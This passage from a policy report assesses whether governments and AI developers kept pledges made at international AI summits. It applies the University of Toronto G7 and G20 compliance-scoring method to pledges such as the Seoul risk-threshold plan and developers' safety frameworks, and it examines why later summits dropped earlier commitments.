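| UN panel and dialogue (Paris) | United Nations | None | No | Preliminary report published |
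| Public Interest AI platform (Paris) | Current AI, with over $400 million committed | None | A possible echo | Spending just begun; a trial chatbot |
| Energy observatory (Paris) | IEA | 10 April 2025 | No | Open since June 2025 |
| Work observatories (Paris) | International Labour Organisation and OECD | None | No | First year discussed at a conference |
| Safety frameworks (Seoul) | Each developer | The Paris summit | Yes | 12 of 20 developers have one |
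| Threshold pledge (Seoul) | Nobody | Before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | No | No proposal published |

A mention in the next declaration made little visible difference. The interim version of the Safety Report already existed when the Seoul ministers noted the report, so the mention can't have caused that work. The developers' frameworks are the better test. Governments noted the commitments behind them in Paris, and the number of developers with a framework did not rise over the following year.

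Deadlines alone did little to keep pledges going either. The threshold pledge had a target date, but no official had to meet it. The energy agency had staff building the observatory, which opened two months after the agency's own target date.

Two observatories exist even though the Paris endorsers did not firmly promise them. The endorsers only welcomed the energy observatory and recognised a need that the work network would meet. Such verbs do not create a commitment under the University of Toronto's coding manual, so neither observatory is among the seventeen pledges. Two cases can't overturn the manual's finding that binding verbs go with better compliance, but that finding may apply better to promises that governments carry out themselves than to projects they hand to an agency.

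The pledges that were carried on each had a responsible organisation, usually with its own money or staff. They were also easier to keep. A team of scientists can finish a report, and an agency can publish electricity data, without anyone else having to give something up. Shared thresholds and tests before release, however, would limit what companies may sell. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget, expert staff and a testing statement that the Seoul leaders cited by name, yet Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public had it. A responsible organisation is probably close to essential for a pledge to last, but it can't deliver a pledge that depends on someone with a good reason to refuse.

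The comparison also favours pledges that are easy to check. An organisation has a website, staff and publications, so anyone can see whether it still exists. Responsibility for the Bletchley pledge to build risk-based national policies is split among 28 governments and the EU. A country that passed a risk-based AI law in 2025 may have been keeping that pledge, or its ministers may have acted without remembering that their predecessors made it.

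## How do the G7 and G20 Research Groups score whether promises were kept?

Two research groups at the University of Toronto regularly assess whether individual governments have kept promises they made jointly. The G7 Research Group has reported since 1996 on promises by the G7, made up of seven large democracies and the EU. The G20 Research Group has done the same since 2008 for the G20, whose members also include China, India and Brazil. Politicians sometimes cite the results. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) quotes a 2015 statement in which the German chancellor Angela Merkel mentioned Toronto's compliance figure of about 80% for the G7 and added that Germany, at 87%, came off "pretty well".

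Scholars, students and professionals write the G7 reports as volunteers. The work receives no direct funding, according to the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). The groups do have some links to governments. The Toronto team worked with Russia's Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration on the G20 Research Group's *G20 2022 Bali Final Compliance Report*, which scores Russia among other countries. The G7 Research Group (2025) also wrote a separate review of G7 action on energy and climate with money from the Canadian government.

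### From declaration to score

Analysts first list the commitments (the groups' word for pledges) in the summit documents. The Global Governance Program sets five tests in its coding manual of 21 May 2026.

| A commitment must be | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Saving energy and developing new sources, counted as two commitments | A list of examples after "including", counted separately |
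| Precise | "Growth", which GDP measures | "Peace" on its own |
| Politically binding | "We will" | "We welcome" |
| About the future | A promise to continue something | Praise for past action |
| Collective | "NATO should", from the G7 | "NATO should", from countries outside NATO |

Applying these tests takes judgement, and the counts vary slightly. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give 148 commitments for the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, while the manual gives 150. The first commitment they assessed, to "peace and stability in the Middle East", is only slightly more precise than "peace".

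Volunteers can't check all of these, so the G7 group usually picks about 20. The G20 group checked 15 from Bali and nine from the 2023 summit in New Delhi. Under the manual, selectors should cover the summit's main themes and documents in rough proportion, and include both current crises and long-term change. After that, they may consider whether members could comply within a year and whether reliable information exists.

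The director of compliance then writes an interpretive guideline for each chosen commitment. It contains the commitment's exact text, definitions of its important words, a history of similar commitments and the conditions for each score. Analysts search government releases first, then material from international organisations and major news outlets. They then give every member one of three scores.

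| Score | Meaning | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Full or nearly full compliance | 100% |
| 0 | Partial compliance, or work in progress | 50% |
| −1 | No compliance, or action against the commitment | 0% |

A commitment's score is the average across members, and a summit's score is the average across commitments. To turn either into a percentage, the group adds 1, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100, so an average of +0.50 becomes 75%.

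That percentage counts partial compliance as half, so it can be higher than the share of promises fully kept. A summit where every government did only part of what it promised would get 50%. Kananaskis scored 80% overall, though members had fully complied in 66% of cases. Of the 160 individual scores in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's results, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1.

The manual has further rules for awkward cases:

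- If analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence, the member gets −1. Wang and colleagues treated silent companies in much the same way. However, the manual's report template tells analysts to leave members without available data out of the average.
- A member whose constitution prevents it from complying gets 0.
- A member that had already done everything before the summit gets +1 if it does not reverse course.
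- For a promise that runs over several years, analysts work out how much a member should have done in the first year.

The manual is inconsistent about how to score multi-year funding promises. One passage divides a $100 billion promise over five years into $20 billion a year, while another warns against using a simple linear model. The Global Governance Program has added rules to the manual over many years, often marked with a date and initials, and has not removed all the contradictions.

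The groups publish an interim and a final report in each cycle. The G7 Research Group's *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit* covered the period up to late December, just before Canada handed the presidency to France. The final report covered actions up to 1 June 2026 and came out on 10 June, days before leaders met in Evian. That timing lets journalists and officials ask about old promises while leaders are making new ones. Scores can also fall between the two reports, as when the score for peace in the Middle East dropped from 94% to 81%.

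### A worked example: AI and equal opportunity at work

At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to try to make sure AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities" in people's working lives. Rudolph and MacKellar's report devotes about 40 pages to this one commitment.

The guideline divides government actions into strong and weak ones. Strong actions include funding research on how AI will change jobs, setting up retraining programmes, and teaching AI skills to marginalised groups. Weak actions include attending meetings, consulting trade unions and voicing support.

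- A member gets +1 for at least four strong actions.
- It gets 0 for one to three strong actions, or for at least four weak ones.
- It gets −1 for no strong actions and fewer than four weak ones, for acting against the commitment, or for promoting AI at work without doing anything for inclusiveness.

France scored 0. Its finance ministry planned an AI training module for its own staff, and a recovery fund gave €400,000 to a company building an AI workshop in Toulon, expected to create about 30 jobs. France also hosted the Paris AI summit, whose topics included the future of work. The analyst decided that France had made many statements of support but taken only "a few strong actions", without significant spending or legal reform.

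The United States scored +1, mostly for what the Biden administration did in its last months, which included putting $504 million into 12 regional technology hubs and $8 million into AI education projects. In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed Biden's main executive order on AI. In April it replaced the rules on how federal agencies use AI and launched a national programme of AI education and apprenticeships.

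The repeals made the American score debatable, because cancelling a strong action can justify a −1 under the guideline. The analyst acknowledged the concern but decided that the changes "do not constitute reversals of inclusive AI policies". That decision is defensible, since the repealed order covered much more than work, but another analyst could have decided differently.

The other six members also got +1. Seven full scores and one partial score average +0.88, or 94%. If the United States had scored 0, the result would have been 88%; at −1, it would have been 81%. The judgement about one country could therefore have lowered the G7's result by 13 percentage points.

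The evidence is also uneven. The entries for Canada, France, Germany and the United States all include the same two G7 ministerial meetings. In Britain's entry, the analyst credits the government with issuing the Paris AI summit statement, which Britain had refused to sign. The entry also lists the government's February 2025 update to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which has little to do with equality at work. Britain probably earned its +1 anyway, since the analyst found a digital inclusion plan and several training schemes. But the entries don't label each action as strong or weak, so readers can't easily redo the count.

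### An easier test at the G20

At its 2023 New Delhi summit, more than two years before the AI summit there, the G20 committed to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members a score of +1 on this commitment, for an average of 100%.

The guideline required action on both cooperation and governance, but it counted verbal affirmation as action and did not require anything new. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN resolution on AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so every G20 country could cite it.

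Under the Apulia guideline, a government that only voiced support four times would have scored 0, whereas in the G20 assessment a government could earn +1 for far less. The 94% and the 100% therefore reflect different standards and don't show that the G20 kept its AI promises better than the G7. In fairness to Raina and Batra, leaders had promised only to cooperate and hold further discussions, and the governments did both.

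### How well does the G7 keep its promises on AI?

John Kirton, who directs both groups, reported in December 2025 that G7 members had complied with AI commitments at an average of 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects since the G7 began. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) concluded from this that governments implement their leaders' joint commitments at home.

The 92% is based on only four commitments, one each from the summits of 2018 (75%), 2019 (100%), 2021 (94%) and 2023 (100%). By Kirton's count, G7 leaders had made 57 AI commitments by the end of the Apulia summit. His table omits the Apulia result, although the group had published it six months earlier.

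Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's June 2026 report assessed two more commitments. G7 members scored 88% for sustaining investment in programmes that help smaller businesses adopt AI, and 88% for using AI to build secure and affordable energy systems. Japan and the United States complied only partially with the first, and Japan and Britain only partially with the second. Adding the Apulia commitment and these two to Kirton's four gives an average of 91% over seven commitments. The average has stayed high so far, but the sample is still small.

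Comparing AI commitments with the 78% figure exaggerates how well leaders have kept them. That figure covers summits since 1975, but leaders made their first AI commitments in 2018, and overall scores at recent summits have mostly been well above 78%. It is fairer to compare each AI commitment with others from the same summit.

| Summit | AI commitments assessed | AI score | Whole summit |
|---|---|---|---|
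| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 94% | 90% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 1 | 100% | 96% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 1 | 94% | 92% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 2 | 88% each | 80% |

On this basis AI was ahead by two to eight points, not fourteen. A lead that small could come from a few lenient judgements.

It is also hard to say whether 80% or 90% is good in absolute terms. The Global Governance Program suggests comparing the scores with how well governments keep their promises at home. It cites researchers at Laval University, who found that four Canadian governments had fulfilled an average of 33% of their campaign pledges after a year and 72% by the end of their mandates. But parties write campaign pledges for a full term, and the Laval researchers used a different method, so the comparison doesn't show that leaders take summit promises more seriously.

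### What makes governments more likely to comply?

After thirty years of scoring, the groups have enough data to look for patterns. In *AI for Global Governance*, Rapson and Kirton analysed 5,994 scores for G7 members and 7,940 for G20 members, looking for features of a commitment or a summit that went with full compliance. Members had fully complied in 62% of G7 cases and 54% of G20 cases.

| Feature | Association with G7 compliance | Association with G20 compliance |
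|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +30% | +55% |
| An official body worked on the same subject | +22% | Not reported |
| The country hosted the summit | +19% | +46% |
| The commitment used more binding language | Not reported | +37% |
| The commitment mentioned a date | Not reported | −40% |
| The commitment mentioned money | Not reported | −55% |

Rapson and Kirton describe these figures as effects on the probability of compliance, but they are almost certainly changes in the odds. Their G7 figure for commitments that mention democracy or human rights is +105%, and a probability of 62% can't more than double. If the figures are changes in the odds, a ministerial meeting would raise a G7 member's chance of full compliance from 62% to about 68%, a useful but modest increase.

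They also found that G20 members were more likely to comply with commitments that referred to other G20 summits. These references may help by reminding officials of what their leaders have already agreed. Progress may also prompt the references, since leaders have reason to mention old projects that are going well and leave out those that aren't.

The evidence on deadlines is mixed. Rapson and Kirton found that G20 commitments with dates had lower compliance. Pirzada (2026), in *G7 France*, recommended that G7 leaders set specific deadlines for climate commitments, and reported 76% compliance with those that had them. That is slightly below the G7's average for all subjects, though climate promises may be harder to keep than most. Dobson (2026), in *G7 France*, reported 90% compliance for development commitments with a one-year timetable.

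The scoring method may explain part of the G20 result. Almost any activity counts as keeping a promise to "promote" something, but if leaders promise to finish by June, analysts can see when they miss the date. A deadline could therefore lower governments' scores even if it made them work harder. Leaders may also save dates and sums of money for their most difficult promises.

Naming an organisation to do or support the work has a mixed record too. In the G7 results, compliance was higher when an official body covered the same subject, and Pirzada found 79% compliance with climate commitments that mentioned the UN climate convention. But *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) found little advantage for G20 commitments that involved international organisations. These averaged +0.36, almost the same as the +0.37 for commitments with a timeline.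 Commitments in which the G20 promised to monitor itself had the highest average, +0.64, but the research group had assessed only four of them, too few to guide the design of a summit.

These findings are too weak to show reliably how to secure compliance. All the characteristics that Rapson and Kirton examined, including economic conditions, explained only 7.3% of the variation in compliance at the G7 and 8.3% at the G20. They accept that much of the rest may be due to unknown factors or chance. They consider ministerial meetings and binding language the most plausible causes of compliance, because meetings help officials coordinate and binding language creates urgency.

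A separate machine-learning model correctly predicted compliance in 88% of the G7 cases and 86% of the G20 cases that the researchers had held back for testing. Such predictions may help officials spot promises at risk. But a model can predict well by learning which countries and subjects usually score highly, without showing how to improve compliance.

### Are the scores too generous?

Vague promises seem to score well. All G7 members fully complied with their Kananaskis commitment to "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which nearly any environmental programme would satisfy. The lowest score from that summit, 31%, was for developing a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. That commitment required the G7 to produce a specific document with agreed criteria, and no member fully complied.

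Kirton answered this criticism in a section he added to the manual in March 2026. He sorted the 20 Kananaskis commitments by their verbs and, using interim scores, found that members had complied more with ambitious commitments (78%) than with unambitious ones (35%). If that were right, easy promises would not be inflating the average.

But the 35% reflects a penalty as well as compliance. Kirton halved the scores of the unambitious commitments to calculate an "ambition-adjusted" total of 61%. Without the penalty, they averaged about 70%, eight points below the ambitious group. Much of that gap came from the minerals roadmap, which was in the unambitious group because the manual lists "develop a roadmap" as unambitious wording. Without it, the other seven averaged about 76%, almost level with the ambitious group.

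A promise's verb is a poor guide to how hard the promise is to keep. "Promote" counts as ambitious, so a promise to promote investment in quantum technology went into the higher group and scored 100%. The evidence doesn't show that harder promises score higher. Kirton's adjusted total is still sensible, because it gives governments less credit for promising to carry on as before.

Another criticism is that the groups score what governments do rather than what it achieves. A retraining scheme can earn credit even if nobody who completes it finds a job. The Global Governance Program accepts this limit and treats results as a separate question to study after compliance. This is a reasonable way to judge whether leaders kept their word, particularly when the outcome depends on companies or other countries. But there is some reason for caution about effects, because according to *The G20 and Global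 Governance*, Mina Baliamoune studied the G7 summits from 1975 to 1992 and found low compliance and no evidence that their announcements affected a range of economic and financial variables.

Governments might also have done the same things without a summit. The US entry for Apulia begins with a group of AI fellows who started work on 17 June 2024, two days after the assessment period opened, so officials must have planned the programme earlier. The manual doesn't require strict proof that a summit caused an action, and even action that fulfils a commitment by chance can count. It also warns that nobody can attribute an action entirely to a summit without tracing how the decision was made.

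This is probably the most serious weakness for using the scores to show that summits work. To show that, researchers would need to compare members with similar countries that made no promise, or follow individual decisions through government records. The scores are better suited to the simpler question of whether a government's conduct matched its promise.

Finally, the average depends on which promises the group selects. The group considers whether a promise can be kept within a year and whether information is available, which could favour easier promises. The Global Governance Program replies that these criteria are secondary and that it mainly aims for a representative set. The 2025 selection did include several commitments on which members did badly.

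With so few AI commitments in each set, however, the selection can leave out successes as well as failures. Kirton counted 48 AI commitments at Kananaskis, and the group assessed two of them. Leaders had also told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of 2025, and energy and environment ministers produced one in Toronto that October. This was one of the clearest promises in the G7's AI statement, with a named product and a deadline, but it was not among the 20 commitments chosen, so it did not count toward the G7's score.

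## What happens when that scoring is applied to AI summit pledges?

Nobody appears to have published Toronto-style scores for governments' AI summit pledges. The existing trackers grade companies. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticizes the New Delhi declaration for setting up no way to track voluntary commitments.

The closest thing to a scoring system for summit pledges is still being prepared. In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub that will "begin to track actions emerging from international summits" and open to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit. Organisations will document their own actions on the hub, and a separate annual report will independently assess the results. The announcement includes no plan to score governments.

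AI summit pledges have appeared in one Toronto assessment, but only as evidence of compliance with a different commitment. Raina and Batra gave the United States full marks for the G20's 2023 commitment to cooperate on AI governance, and they listed its endorsement of the Seoul texts, including the ministers' plan to identify risk thresholds, among its actions. The US therefore earned credit for making the threshold pledge, whether or not it kept it.

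The scores below are illustrative. Toronto's analysts spend two to five months collecting evidence on a commitment, and a search on that scale could change several of these scores.

### Four sentences, one from each summit

A scorer first has to decide which sentences are commitments. The table applies the Global Governance Program's tests to one sentence from each summit. All four sentences pass the program's remaining test, which requires a commitment to be discrete.

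| Sentence | Precise? | Politically binding? | About the future? | Binds the endorsers? | Commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network" of safety research | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul: "plan to collaborate" in order "to identify thresholds" | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris: "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a weak one |
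| New Delhi: "we take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI" | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The programme's list of binding verbs omits "resolve" but includes "are determined to", which means much the same. The Seoul sentence is harder to score because the ministers went on to mention an "ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit. The programme excludes general statements of aspiration but accepts statements "with specified parameters". A deadline is a parameter, so the proposals can count as part of the commitment.

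The Paris sentence, quoted here from the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, qualifies because it has a firm verb and because a promise to continue existing work counts as a promise about the future. But "addressing" could cover almost anything a government does about disinformation. Nearly every endorser would probably get full marks, so this sentence could well produce the highest and least informative score of the three that qualify. Kirton's ambition adjustment would at least halve that score, since he treats promises to continue as unambitious.

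The New Delhi sentence does not count as a commitment, mainly because its verb, "note", does not commit the endorsers to anything. In the text from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, they also call the Charter "voluntary and non-binding" and do not say they will do anything about it. The declaration's other "take note of" clauses probably fail for the same reason. Context can override the verb, but here it supports the same conclusion, since only about a quarter of the endorsers had backed the Charter.

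Two other New Delhi sentences have a better claim to count as commitments. In one, the endorsers "recognize" that a set of voluntary principles on efficient AI "would guide us". The programme's manual is inconsistent about that verb. Under its rules, "recognize the importance" creates no commitment, but a list Kirton added in 2020 includes "recognize" among weak commitment verbs.

In the other sentence, endorsers "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. The verb is binding, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence of shared understanding. A lenient coder might still accept the pledge, as the G20 group accepted a promise to promote cooperation and discussion. Compliance would then depend on the programme's dictionary, which defines "work towards" as active diplomacy, such as drafting proposals, and excludes "merely tagging along with the consensus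 reached". A government that had only endorsed the declaration would therefore get no credit.

### Scoring the threshold pledge

In their sentence in the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers give both a method (collaborating with companies, civil society and academics) and a hoped-for product (proposals before the Paris summit). A scorer could base a guideline on either.

| Score | If the pledge was to collaborate | If the pledge was to produce proposals before Paris |
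|---|---|---|
| +1 | Organised work on thresholds with companies and with academics or civil society | Put a proposal to the other endorsers, alone or jointly |
| 0 | Joined such work, or organised closely related work | Began work meant to lead to a proposal |
| −1 | Did neither | Did neither |

The next table applies both guidelines to three endorsers, using public evidence about the period between the two summits and the expert session in Paris.

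| Endorser | Evidence | Collaborate | Produce proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Its safety institute co-organised the November 2024 conference on safety frameworks and the Paris session on thresholds | +1 | 0 |
| France | It co-chaired a working group with companies and civil society that mapped AI governance, including safety frameworks | 0 | −1 |
| European Union | Its AI Office was on the conference's guest list and took part in the Paris session | 0 | −1 |
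| Average | | +0.33, or 67% | −0.67, or 17% |

The same evidence gives 67% or 17%, depending on which half of one sentence the scorer treats as the promise.

Each score is open to argument. Britain's 0 for proposals is generous, because the organisers of the Paris session described the process as just starting when the proposals were already due. The EU's 0 for collaborating is also generous, because the programme ends the assessment period just before the next summit opens. A strict analyst would therefore exclude the Paris session and count only an invitation to a conference. A more lenient analyst might raise the EU's scores, because the EU was then drafting its code of practice for AI developers.

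The United States is harder to score. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's invitation to the November conference is weak evidence, and a thorough search might well find more, because the US had its own AI safety institute. If the search found nothing, a scorer could either leave the US out or give it −1, because the manual's rules on missing evidence conflict. A −1 would lower the score for collaborating from 67% to 50% and the score for proposals from 17% to 13%.

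The manual's rules also conflict on which half of the pledge matters more. Scorers are meant to give more weight to whichever part comes first in the text, which favours collaboration, but also to the more specific part, especially if it has a timetable, which favours the proposals.

One compromise would be to follow the G20 group's guideline on AI, which required two kinds of action for +1 and gave 0 for taking only the broader one. A similar guideline here would require both collaboration and a proposal for +1. Britain, France and the EU would each get 0, which converts to an average of 50%, even though no government had published a proposal.

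The reading based on proposals is the best of the three, because collaboration was the means and the ministers attached the date to the proposals. Anyone who saw only the 67% would think the plan had mostly worked.

### Scoring the developers

The developers' commitments are easier to score because others have already tallied the results. ITU reported the Seoul Commitment Tracker's results as six full, four partial and six failed, which gives an average of (6 − 6) / 16 = 0, or 50%.

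Counting only whether a company published a safety framework gives a better result. Twelve of the 20 signatories did, so the average is (12 − 8) / 20 = +0.20, or 60%. For comparison, Kirton reported a G7 average of 78% across all subjects, or +0.56.

The 50% and 60% figures are not directly comparable, because the tracker and METR's lists of published frameworks differ in date, depth and the companies they cover. Comparing the same companies across both sources helps to separate these differences.

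| Test | Companies | Full, partial, none | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met every part of the commitments, February 2025 | Original 16 | 6, 4, 6 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Published a framework, March 2025 | Original 16 | 10, 0, 6 | +0.25 | 63% |
| Published a framework, December 2025 | All 20 | 12, 0, 8 | +0.20 | 60% |
| Wrote down conditions for halting both development and deployment, December 2025 | All 20 | 6, 5, 9 | −0.15 | 43% |

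Leaving out the four late signatories raises the publication score only from 60% to 63%, because two of them published frameworks and two did not. The score depends much more on how strict the test is. For the same 20 companies in the same month, it falls from 60% to 43% when the test is whether the framework contains the promise to halt, rather than whether a framework exists.

Even the 43% is now out of date. If a scorer moved Anthropic from full to partial because of its February 2026 rewrite, the result would be 40%. If the scorer also accepted the Future of Life Institute reviewers' view that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises, the result would fall to 33%, although the evidence against Google is thin.

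These figures do not show that companies keep their word less often than governments do. The G7 average includes many promises that a member can satisfy with a few supportive programmes, whereas companies were scored on whether they had a framework. The G7's critical-minerals roadmap is a better comparison because it was also a promise of a particular document, and it scored 31%. Commitments could also be compared by subject, which narrows the gap slightly. The G7's 22 assessed digital commitments averaged 74% in *G7 France*, the volume that contains Dobson's chapter.

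### Where the method fits badly

Toronto's method assumes that the same governments make promises together and meet again, but the AI summits have no fixed membership. Only eighteen countries and the EU endorsed all four of the broad government texts, so the averages for Seoul and New Delhi would describe different groups. A rise from one to the other might mean that governments had become more reliable, or just that more reliable governments had joined.

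The Global Governance Program scores the EU separately from its member states, on the grounds that national governments keep a good deal of freedom even where the EU has legal authority. This works in the G7, where only three members belong to the EU. But the EU and all 27 of its member states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so a single EU law could raise 28 of the 89 scores.

The method has no real place for companies. The programme calls the actions non-governmental bodies take in response to a leaders' promise "second-order compliance", but developers at Seoul made their own promises. Combining their scores with those of governments would produce a figure that described neither group. Scorers could also credit governments for what companies did, for instance by giving South Korea a point because Naver published a framework.

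Many of the pledges are collective, so it isn't clear what each government had to do. For example, Britain does most of the organising for the International AI Safety Report, while most other Bletchley governments only nominate an expert. A scorer could give every government +1 because the report exists, for an average of 100%, or give Britain +1 and the others 0 for doing less, for an average of about 52%.

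The G7 and G20 also make collective promises, and analysts usually assess these by looking for separate national actions. This works better for a promise to support small businesses, which each government can keep at home, than for a promise to produce a single report or a shared set of thresholds.

The uneven gaps between summits are a smaller problem. Governments had less than seven months between Bletchley and Seoul and less than nine between Seoul and Paris. New Delhi followed a year later, and Geneva will come sixteen months after that. Slow projects would therefore have scored worse at Seoul than at Geneva. But G20 summits have also come at irregular intervals, and Raina and Batra simply assessed a thirteen-month period.

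The hardest problem is that the AI summits have no stable group of participants with an interest in the group's record. The G7 group publishes its final report days before the same leaders meet again, and each member can compare itself with seven others that it knows well. A government that scored poorly on a Seoul pledge could decline to sign the next declaration, as six endorsers of the threshold pledge did at Paris for other reasons. The host would also have little reason to defend an average score that mostly reflected others' promises.

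Scoring pledges this way also takes a lot of work. Raina and Batra's chapter on AI is 85 pages long and covers 20 members. At that rate, assessing all 89 New Delhi endorsers on one pledge would take nearly 380 pages.

### The fewest changes that would help

Four changes would make the scores meaningful without replacing the method:

- Score a pledge only for those who made it, and publish the results pledge by pledge instead of averaging them into a score for the summit. A government that skips the next declaration would still have to answer for the last one.
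- Give a joint product one score, according to whether it existed by its due date. Add scores for individual governments only where the text gives each of them something to do.
- Keep companies in a separate table, and state the test beside every figure. "60% published a framework" is useful information, while "developers scored 60%" is not.
- Publish the guideline and the due date soon after the summit, before anyone knows the results. For the threshold pledge, this would have settled in June 2024 whether collaborating was enough.

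The programme's analysts normally treat a G20 commitment as running until the next summit unless the text gives another date. The same rule would give a deadline to the eleven of the seventeen AI summit pledges that have none. The deadline would be crude, since some pledges need years, but the scale allows a score of 0 for work in progress.

Scoring joint products once would also make the results much clearer. The scientific report would get +1 because it came out on time, and the threshold proposals would get −1 unless a government could show it had circulated one privately. Britain's work on thresholds could go in a note beside the score, but it should not result in a 67% success score for a missing document.

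A summit may be the wrong time to check on developers, because their most important promises apply whenever they release a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes asking, for each release, whether the company notified the relevant authorities and gave outside assessors its risk assessments and access for evaluation. The Seoul text doesn't require all of that, so a scorer would have to ask only about what companies promised there. Even so, the scorer would have asked about outside testing when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google didn't give a clear answer until five months later.

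The four summits have produced seventeen checkable pledges, fewer than the 20 or so that the G7 group assesses every year. A scorer could therefore cover all of them and avoid the argument over which pledges to include that follows the G7 scores. Partnership on AI's hub could publish a table of the scores before Geneva, provided it did not rely only on what organisations chose to report about themselves.

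## Why did later summits say so little about earlier pledges, and what could change that?

At Paris and New Delhi, governments could have reported on each of the main earlier pledges in a sentence, without a scoring system, but they did so for almost none of them. There are four plausible explanations. First, hosts set the agenda, and no office keeps a record of old pledges. Second, governments changed, especially in the United States. Third, many of the later endorsers had made none of the early pledges. Fourth, later hosts thought the early agenda was too narrow.

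These explanations are hard to tell apart because the hosts, the American president, the membership and the theme all changed between Seoul and Paris, just when most of the pledges disappeared.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts or chairs | South Korea and the UK | France and India | India |
| US president | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Endorsing countries that had also endorsed Bletchley | 25 of 27 | 23 of 57 | 27 of 87 |
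| Theme | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Innovation and the public interest | Development and access |
| Earlier pledges dropped | 0 of 7 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 15 |

The country counts use the ministers' statement for Seoul and the Indian embassy's list for New Delhi. From Paris onwards they include New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late. Three summits are too few for the totals to show which of the four explanations is right, but the explanations also make different predictions about who would drop which pledges.

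### Hosts and the missing record

If hosts' choices are the main cause, each declaration should reflect its host's interests. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes that pattern at all four summits. Seoul, the only summit that the previous host helped to run, also has the best record of following up on earlier pledges. In a 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues listed "built-in continuity" among the advantages of joint hosting and gave Seoul as an example.

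Overlap between hosts did much less to carry earlier pledges forward at New Delhi. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, and France co-chaired one of India's working groups, yet the New Delhi declaration names none of the Paris initiatives. Involving the previous host seems to help only if the new host wants to address earlier pledges.

The lack of a secretariat can explain only some of the omissions. Velasco and colleagues warned that leaving the work to each host can lead to irregular record-keeping and loss of knowledge. That would explain missing details, such as the Seoul leaders' failure to say which countries had set up safety institutes, but not the omission of things the hosts plainly knew. For example, India's technology minister had written a foreword to the latest scientific report, and the Franco-Indian map of AI governance covered developers' safety frameworks.

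The G7 shows that a small group with stable membership can also lose track of earlier commitments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2026, around the time of a digital ministers' meeting. A month later, the leaders' texts from the Évian summit did not mention the process. France hosted that summit too. One omission proves little, but this one can't be attributed to new members.

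### Changes of government

Changes of government do not seem to be the main reason later summits said so little about earlier pledges. France and India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi, who were still in office when their governments presided over the summits that left its pledges out. Britain still runs the secretariat of the scientific report, even though its governing party changed in July 2024.

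Political change in Washington matters more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his RUSI commentary that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were shifting, and that Paris was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities". But this can explain only so much, because the paragraph on Bletchley and Seoul was in its final form ten days after Donald Trump took office, and drafts had been circulating since before the inauguration. French officials could have been anticipating American objections since the election in November, which the drafts would not show. But they kept references to the UN that the Americans reportedly opposed, so they were not removing everything that might offend.

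The new US administration probably made the Seoul pledges harder to renew, but that is a poor explanation for why later summits did not report on them. A declaration could have noted that 12 companies had published safety frameworks without committing the United States to anything.

### New members

The membership figures fit the third explanation well. Nearly all the countries at the Seoul ministers' meeting had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and they dropped nothing from it. At New Delhi, fewer than a third of the countries had endorsed it.

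There is also some evidence that a larger group of governments has different priorities. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A host that invites ninety governments should expect them to put training and computing power ahead of model evaluations.

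Changes in membership probably explain only part of why later summits said so little about earlier pledges. The Seoul ministers were almost the same group as at Bletchley, yet they properly reviewed only one of seven pledges and repeated earlier pledges more than they reported on them. At Paris, 34 of the countries that endorsed the statement had never endorsed Bletchley's, yet all of them accepted a paragraph praising the Bletchley summit. Countries willing to do that would be unlikely to refuse a clause saying that the summit's scientific report had been published.

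### A narrow agenda

Later hosts openly wanted a different subject. Banners in the main hall in Paris read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to a RUSI commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet. An article published after the summit by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, described even the choice of "statement" over "declaration" in the title as a deliberate lowering of ambition.

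Dislike of the safety agenda does not fully explain the dropped pledges, because pledges on other subjects were dropped too. New Delhi is a fair test, since India shared most of France's priorities. Its drafters dropped 11 of the 12 pledges from Bletchley and Seoul, but they also dropped two of the three from Paris. The third has only a doubtful counterpart in the New Delhi declaration.

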